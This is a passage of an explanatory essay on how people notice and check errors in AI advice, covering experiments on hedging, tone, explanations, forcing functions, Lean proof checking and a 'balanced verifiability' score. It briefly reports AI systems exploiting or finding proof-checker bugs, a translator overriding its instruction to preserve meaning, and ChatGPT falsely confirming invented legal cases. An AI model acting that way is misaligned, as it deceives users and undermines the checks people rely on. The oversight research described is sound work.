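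Fok and Weld also claim that most decision tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, nobody can confirm in advance that a prisoner will commit another crime after release, because this depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. An explanation may still expose an absurd mistake, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI can also give a believable reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a correct one. If the answer is correct, a person who spots the bad reason may reject it, and even if they don't, they have to solve the problem from scratch.

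The tasks in their table are mostly predictions and classifications, such as estimating incomes, apartment prices and the risk of reoffending. People also ask chatbots many questions whose answers are on a label or an official website, so they can probably check a larger share of everyday advice than the table suggests. They still have to know what a right answer looks like. In the maze, they only need to know that a path can't go through a wall.

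### Christiano and Wentworth on whether checking is easier

Two researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about how far the Sudoku example generalises. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could not have come up with. It is easier to confirm that quantum mechanics explains the evidence than to invent it, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. Christiano accepts that some work is hard to judge, but says the person who requested it can then ask for something clearer.

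John Wentworth thinks buyers often don't know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he researched any one thing in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He wouldn't have noticed the flaw when he bought the product, so the manufacturer would have had no reason to fix it. Wentworth says that testing this prediction properly would take a lot of research into many different products. One commenter had the opposite impression, that learning about popular products mostly turned up clever features. Wentworth and Christiano had already argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are any good.

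In the comments, Wentworth gives cases where more research would not solve the problem. He could not check even a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones. In another case, 100 workers build a product that works only if all of them do their jobs correctly. It fails, and the worker who made one connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether the connector caused the failure. Someone who follows a dozen pieces of business advice and goes bankrupt has much the same difficulty telling whether a particular piece was at fault.

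They also disagree about hidden flaws. Christiano concedes that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but says it is quite easy to confirm a hole that somebody has pointed out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same point about using a second model to find bugs. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice any flaws that were hard to confirm even after someone pointed them out, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano answers that researchers can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

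Christiano and Wentworth disagree partly because they ask different questions. Christiano compares the effort of checking work with the effort of doing it, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to delegate. Wentworth asks whether the buyer ends up with what they wanted, which is closer to the situation of someone reading advice. A patient may be unable to check a course of treatment even if checking it is far easier than devising it. Christiano's examples also mostly involve specialists who can run experiments and demand revisions, while many people who consult a chatbot have only the reply and a few minutes to judge it.

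### What the advice leaves out

A reader can find false statements in advice by checking each one, but can't check a statement that was left out. Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to get it repaired. The chatbot compares three kinds of repair, gives accurate prices and explains how to find a qualified engineer, but doesn't mention that in many places the landlord has to pay. The tenant could confirm every sentence and still spend several hundred pounds unnecessarily.

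*Tools versus agents* describes the same problem for an AI that lists plans for people to choose from. The list might leave out the good plans. People can judge the listed plans only by the AI's summaries, which might run to a few lines for a plan with thousands of steps, and they depend on the AI to select which consequences to include.

Another of Fok and Weld's mazes has three exits, and the task is to find the one closest to the entrance. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it. Tracing the path confirms that it reaches the exit, but not that this exit is the closest, because the other two paths aren't shown. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest path to every exit, since they could then compare the lengths. People would still have to rely on the AI to some extent, because they could confirm that each path is open but not that it is the shortest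 one to its exit.

A reader can detect omissions in a chatbot's advice by comparing it with a list, from another source, of what it should contain. For medicines, the leaflet in the box lists the main risks. A tenant could use a housing charity's guide in the same way. Someone without such a list can ask the chatbot what it left out, and the answer may be useful, but it can have gaps too.

Fok and Weld mention a design in which the AI presents the evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. This would help a little, because the case against the favourite would be harder to overlook, but the AI would still decide which options to include.

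### Machine-checked proof

An AI's work is now easiest to check in mathematics, because a computer can do the checking that the Kepler referees couldn't complete. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program called the *kernel* then checks every step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow from the rules. Nobody has to read the proof. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists.

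On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean would reject a step that depended on it.

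The check can be very fast. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Very large proofs need more powerful machines. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes Xena to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

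The kernel is also software, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in it, which could let a false proof through. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that users can run the same proof through several independently written programs. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

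A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed. Someone would notice this particular mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement.

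A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it does have a proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) starts from the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (a closed interval, for example) has a highest point. One of its faulty translations reduces this to the trivial statement that for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function, since each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it would think it proved the real theorem.

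Even an honest attempt at translation can hide the error the check is meant to find. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose dimensions didn't match. Lean would not accept the step as written, so the system corrected it, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. *AIProver* (2026) has the AI compare the original theorem with the formal statement clause by clause, then look for anything in the formal version that the original doesn't call for. According to its instructions, such mismatches "all survive the compiler", the program that processes the code.

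Comparing the two statements is usually easy for an expert, but not always. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. In other cases the statement is very long. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what it states, and the mathematician behind Xena has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

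Most advice is never written as a formal statement, and writing one would not always help. When GPT-4o-mini approved the oversized paracetamol doses, its arithmetic was right. Lean could confirm that arithmetic instantly, but it would not detect that the advice was wrong if the formal statement omitted the single-dose limit.

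## Noticing a possible error and deciding to look it up

The user can find out whether the tablets are safe with the lemon drink by reading the ingredients on the two packets. But few people look something up after every answer from a chatbot. Usually they do so only once they doubt the answer, and that doubt has to come from the text or from what they already know.

### Wording and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its text. The researchers gave 122 people 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities,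 which chatbot users don't normally see.

Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, people rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. If ratings of right and wrong answers vary by the same amount, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' confidence held a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader. These models are old, and the gap may be different for current ones.

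In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the answers opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The wording strongly affected how likely people thought the answer was to be right. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% with none.

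Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. There, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly, because most of them knew little about the subjects and couldn't get from doubting an answer to finding the right one, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

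In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Most participants also saw answers from a search engine with a built-in language model, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

| Questions answered correctly | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with "I'm not sure" on half its answers |
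|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% |

The hedges helped people on the questions the AI got wrong and did no harm on the others, even though the researchers had placed them at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. People in this group said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the rest. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Even with hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

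A hedge should be more useful if it appears mostly on wrong answers. A model can also decline to answer, but how much this protects the reader depends on how often the model guesses instead.

Two models could each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly but differ in how often the answers they give are wrong. If one answers 12 of the other 20 questions wrongly and declines eight, about 13% of its answers are wrong. If the other answers only one wrongly and declines 19, about 1% of its answers are wrong. A user would have far less reason to doubt the second model's answers, because it would have declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

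### Tone and what the reader already knows

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar report that people found a health assistant's false answers more credible when it was more conversational. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test the assistant. Each person asked it one question and got a false answer. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar think a conversational style makes people forget their usual assumption that machines are mechanical and lack judgment. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style made people worse at telling true from false or just more willing to believe anything.

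In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three wrongly. For about half of the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These people had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as the other participants. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it fell just short of statistical significance. The warm tone therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. It had no measurable effect on whether they looked anything up.

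The most obvious reason to doubt an answer is that it conflicts with something the reader knows. Someone who knows that cold remedies often contain paracetamol will spot the mistake about the lemon drink immediately. But merely feeling familiar with a subject can do harm. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. One possible reason is that a plausible mistake can fit what a person half remembers better than the truth does.

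People also give up answers they would have got right by themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline any question. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined only 3%. Participants who were not paid for accuracy answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

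Declining to answer matters here because people who realise they don't know something have a reason to look it up. The advice seems to have removed that reason. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and people with AI rated theirs at 75.9. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. When it appeared automatically, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

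People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. They asked the AI for advice less often, and the AI users among them answered 17% of the questions correctly, compared with 10% without payment. But these AI users declined only 2% of the questions and got about 81% wrong, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without AI lost an average of 1.3 cents.

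These participants may have been acting reasonably, since most people would expect a chatbot to know what colour a film team wears, and several newer models often answered the easier questions correctly when Marcoccia and colleagues tried them. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The researchers didn't record whether anybody consulted another source. The experiments do show that a wrong answer can make people feel that they know something, so they may not suspect an error even in a subject they know nothing about.

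### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a $200 battery fits their electric bike, and the shop doesn't accept returns. The chatbot says yes. The shopper could spend ten minutes looking for the specifications, and values that time at $5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- *q* is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one.
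- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

The check saves an average of p × q × L, so it pays when

p × q × L > c

If the shopper has a 50% chance of catching an error and the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the check costs $5 and saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × $200 = $10. If the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, the check saves an average of $2, which is less than it costs. The shopper breaks even when the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time.

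The formula leaves out the chance that a check makes someone reject a right answer. If this happens to 5% of right answers and each rejection costs $50 in lost benefit, the break-even error rate rises from 5% to about 7.3%. But *L* can be much larger than $200. If an error could lead to an overdose, checking is worthwhile even when the chance of an error is tiny.

At an error rate of 2%, then, the shopper is right not to check, even if grading by outcome would count every wrong battery as over-reliance. But only the chatbot's accuracy protects these shoppers. Of every 1,000 who ask and buy without checking, 20 lose $200, even though they could read the answer before buying.

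Readers can improve on this if their suspicion leads them to check the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reader checks only those that seem doubtful, including 10% of the right ones. The next table compares two such readers. One tells right answers from wrong ones as poorly as the people in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (a d′ of 0.32). The other does so about as well as was possible using the models' internal confidence (a d′ of 1).

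| What the reader checks | Answers checked | Cost of checking | Errors caught | Loss from other errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | 0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Everything | 1,000 | $5,000 | 10 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Doubtful answers, with poor suspicion | 101 | $510 | 1.7 | $3,660 | $4,170 |
| Doubtful answers, with better suspicion | 106 | $530 | 3.9 | $3,220 | $3,750 |

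When a reader is poor at telling which answers might be wrong, only about 3% of the answers they doubt are wrong, so even those aren't worth checking. For a reader who is better at this, the figure is about 7%, which is above the break-even rate, but they still catch only four errors out of 20.

A more accurate model can lead to more uncaught errors, because people may stop checking its answers. Suppose a model is wrong 6% of the time, and shoppers who know this check every answer and catch half the errors. Then 30 wrong answers in 1,000 get through. If a new version is wrong only 4% of the time, checking costs more than it saves, and if everybody stops, 40 get through. The shoppers are still better off, because their losses average $8 per answer, compared with $11 for losses and checking before. But if somebody else bears the loss, such as a patient or a client, that person is worse off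 with the more accurate model.

In practice nobody knows *p* for a particular question, so users have to guess it from experience, which is misleading when errors are rare. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a user has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors at all in 50 answers. The user may also miss errors that do occur, which makes the chatbot seem even more reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues connect their results to older research on *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch an automated system less closely as trust in it grows. Watching less closely is sensible up to a point, but a person who has stopped paying attention won't notice when they ask about something the chatbot handles badly.

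Paying attention is also tiring. *VizCopilot* (2025) argues that chatbots demand more monitoring than people can keep up during everyday work. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking. A user who checked all of these would spend most of the conversation looking things up.

### What people do in practice

People search far less once they have an answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people without AI reported doing their own internet search for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for those who saw AI answers without hedges. Those who saw the AI answers also took longer, averaging 2.13 minutes per question compared with 1.57 for people without AI.

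Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. But participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one.

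Searching also did little good, since the number of ordinary pages that people opened didn't predict whether they answered correctly. The researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree, and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. So *q* was unusually low, and a question with a clear official answer would have been easier to check. Participants probably checked more than people usually do, because they had a search button beside every answer and were earning £12.50 an hour.

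Some people say they check when it matters. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with open questions about ChatGPT. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it less for things that had to be correct. Another relied on it for everyday questions and purchases, but never for important questions in fields they knew nothing about. This is roughly what the formula recommends, because an error on an important question causes a larger loss. Only 11% of participants described deliberately adjusting their trust in this way.

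About two-thirds of the people who used ChatGPT said they had come across an invented or false answer, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. More than half of those who had come across one said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content. This isn't very reassuring, because they could report only the errors they had noticed.

Larger surveys suggest that many people don't check at all. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another by EY in which fewer than a third of users checked regularly. The true rate of checking may be lower, because people exaggerate how much they check. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants named the linked sources as a basis for their answers to 64% to 72% of the questions, but they had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some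 may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

Lawyers have failed to check even when it would have been easy and the stakes were high. In 2023 a New York lawyer in a lawsuit against an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cases didn't exist, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Other lawyers have since filed invented citations, despite the publicity.

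The cost of checking can't explain why the lawyer didn't check. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and a search takes two minutes, checking a citation costs $10. The search would almost certainly reveal an invented case, so *q* is close to 1. Even if the loss were only the $5,000 fine, checking would save money on average if more than one citation in 500 were invented. The lawyer told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could make up cases, so he had put *p* at about zero. An invented citation looks just like a real one, so he saw nothing on the page to change his mind.

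Programmers have a more organised way of checking, since at many companies a colleague reviews each change before it goes into the product. AI can write code much faster than a person, so it can leave reviewers with far more to read. If a firm's developers propose twice as many changes with AI and the firm later reverses the same share of them, the number of reversed changes also doubles.

An unchanged share of reversed changes would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that review worked as well as before. If the number of changes doubles, so does the number of reversals, and a firm can reverse a faulty change only after somebody has found the fault. Reviewers with twice as much code also have to spend less time on each change, get help, or give up other work. If they give up other work, each check displaces more important work as the amount of code grows, and more changes no longer seem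 worth reading carefully.

### Warnings and making people think first

Most chatbots come with a general warning that they can make mistakes. Such a warning is easy to add, but it doesn't identify which answers to doubt. In the experiment with logic questions and jars of beans, Bo and colleagues compared a warning of this kind with two other interventions. Every answer in the warning condition ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", followed by a reason. The second intervention highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third left out the answer and gave only the reasoning, so people had to work out the conclusion. The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and advice that would not. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards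 it.

| | Logic: helpful advice followed | Logic: unhelpful advice followed | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| General warning | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

The warning helped most on the logic questions, where people followed less bad advice and slightly more good advice. But this result was barely statistically significant, and Bo and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they ran. The warning did not clearly improve results on the jars. In the earlier experiment by Peters and Scharlau, an instruction to be cautious had almost no effect. A warning that appears on every answer may also become less effective as people get used to it, and no participant in Bo's study saw it more than four times.

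Leaving the answer out of the advice can backfire because it demands extra effort. In the jar task, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first estimate. Many seem to have ignored the advice rather than finish the calculation. People followed good and bad advice equally often, so the intervention reduced over-reliance only by making them rely less on all advice.

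*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that interrupt a person's first reaction and make them think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out another diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice before modern chatbots existed. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time and suggested a substitute. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others had to click a button, choose their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

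When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people followed its suggestion if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if a forcing function made them stop and think. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the forcing function. Even then, people did much worse than those with no AI, who got 49% of the same questions right.

Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing functions and 56% without them. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that the gain on those was offset by a loss on the right ones, where accuracy would have fallen from about 72% to 67%. These two figures are rough, because the difference in overall accuracy is small enough to be chance. If they hold, the same forcing functions would lower overall accuracy with a more accurate AI, from about 71% to 66% if only 2% of its suggestions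 were wrong.

People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. Those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from these designs, although the evidence is mixed. People who enjoy thinking hard and those who enjoy it less both got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the first group clearly got better at choosing the best substitute.

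Forcing functions have not always worked in later studies. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was most pronounced among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

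Liao and Sundar gave people false health claims from an assistant. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the claim, which one group had to press and another could ignore. The icon alone didn't reduce trust in the assistant, but people who pressed the button believed the claims less. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed it, and those who chose to press it may have been more doubtful to begin with. Because every claim was false, the experiment can't show whether pressing the button would also have made people doubt true ones.

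All these methods take time on right answers as well as wrong ones. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 answers adds up to more than eight hours, which would cost the bike shopper $250 if ten minutes are worth $5. If 980 of the answers are right, the shopper spends nearly all of that time waiting for good advice. A chatbot could avoid most of this waiting by interrupting only when its internal confidence is low. It would still miss the errors it makes with high confidence, and users who had learned to wait for the interruption would have even less reason to check for those errors.

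## Whether the model's explanations help readers catch mistakes

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and a reader can inspect these reasons without waiting or opening another page. They may expose a mistake. If a chatbot says the tablets are safe with the lemon drink but lists paracetamol in both, an attentive reader will see that the reasons don't support the conclusion. But reasons may also make a wrong answer more convincing. A reader who would have checked a bare "yes" may not check if the chatbot adds that the two products work on different symptoms.

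In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found some support for both. They had 308 people answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. The researchers asked participants not to search the internet, but some answers came with links to sources.

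| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6, so people got slightly more questions right overall but caught fewer of Theta's mistakes. Adding only sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, and including an explanation with the sources reversed most of that reduction.

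Explanations also made people less likely to write a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer wrote one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers exposed the mistake by contradicting themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though the explanations were only a paragraph long, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

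People may miss such faults because they already agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), those who agreed with a model's answer trusted it more and noticed fewer errors in its reasoning. Explanations seem to do less harm when people read the evidence themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Each claim came with two passages of evidence, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. They often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

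### A score for justifications

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure how well a justification helps someone judge an answer. A rater sees a question and a model's answer and decides whether the answer is right. A rater also makes this decision with the justification in view. The researchers sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the justification was correct. In each cell they calculate the share of correct verdicts with the justification. *Balanced verifiability* is the average of the four shares:

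v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Without seeing the model's justifications, a rater accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The table shows how the same rater might do after reading the justifications.

| Cell | Answer | Verdict without justification | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
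| True positive (TP) | Right | Accept | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Reject | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Reject | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accept | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The score is ¼ (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.10), or about 0.61. With the justifications, the rater gives 80 correct verdicts instead of 70, but catches only seven of the 20 wrong answers instead of 10. The score gives the wrong answers as much weight as the right ones, so the improvement on right answers doesn't obscure the drop in wrong answers caught.

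A perfect score is 1. A rater who accepts every answer that comes with a justification scores 0.5, and so does one who ignores the justifications and keeps the first verdict.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge a model's answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, with and without the model's justification. The students had passed a test of mathematics and English, and had up to four minutes for each problem and no paper or calculator. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgments in roughly 150, so it could easily be chance. These students could often work out for themselves whether an answer was right, so they had little to gain from the model's reasoning.

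### What happens as models improve

Nineteen students can't rate thousands of answers, so Zhu and colleagues used three small language models to rate the rest. They used these raters to track two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through *post-training*, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with the four cells combined into right and wrong answers.

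| Stage | Model's accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 32.4% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| After imitation | 65.9% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models more accurate but does not consistently make their answers easier to judge. Their detailed figures are more favourable. For both models and all four sets of questions, the final version scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the version before post-training. But nearly all of the gain was on right answers. On wrong answers, the score fell in three of the eight comparisons and rose by no more than 0.03 in the others.

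Preference training seems to make errors harder to catch. The score on wrong answers fell between the imitation stage and the preference stage in all eight comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every answer more fluent, which removes clues that an answer is wrong. Alternatively, a better model may get only the harder questions wrong, and raters may find those harder to judge however the model writes. Comparing scores on only the questions that a model got wrong at both stages would help separate these explanations.

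Among seven finished models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was 77.9% accurate and scored 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was 95.9% accurate and scored 0.57. Again, the difference was in the wrong answers. When raters saw DeepSeek-V3's justifications, they rejected only 26% of the wrong answers they had rejected without them. Not every model fit the pattern. On the competition problems, for example, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score. The most accurate models also made so few mistakes on the 200 sampled questions that their scores on wrong answers are based on very little data.

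Despite its lower score, the more accurate model still lets fewer errors through. In 1,000 answers to the arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B would make about 221 mistakes and DeepSeek-V3 about 41. At the rates in the study, raters would miss between 52 and 90 of Llama's mistakes and between 30 and 38 of DeepSeek's. Almost all of the protection with DeepSeek comes from its accuracy, and readers' checking adds very little.

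The main weakness of these results is that the raters were language models rather than people. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between the two on the 40 problems using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. When the raters saw the justifications, κ was about 0.5. Zhu and colleagues call this high agreement, although statisticians usually call it moderate. The paper also checked agreement only on mathematics, but then used the model raters for general knowledge.

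The raters also had to judge an answer immediately when they saw its justification, but could write out some reasoning first when they didn't. This combination matched the students best. When raters could reason both times, however, they judged 85.0% of answers to the 40 problems correctly without the justification and 90.8% with it. The raters may therefore have accepted some wrong answers because they had no chance to reason first. Hurried readers may do the same, but the low scores aren't evidence that careful readers would.

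### Adding information from outside

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve justifications by rewriting them without changing the answers. On the arithmetic problems, rewriting them as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language lowered the scores for all three models by up to 0.08. The effects elsewhere were mixed. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain usually raised scores by less than 0.02. Making every answer sound uncertain worked about as well, and the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers needed hedging.

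Two other methods worked better, and both bring in information that the original justification doesn't contain.

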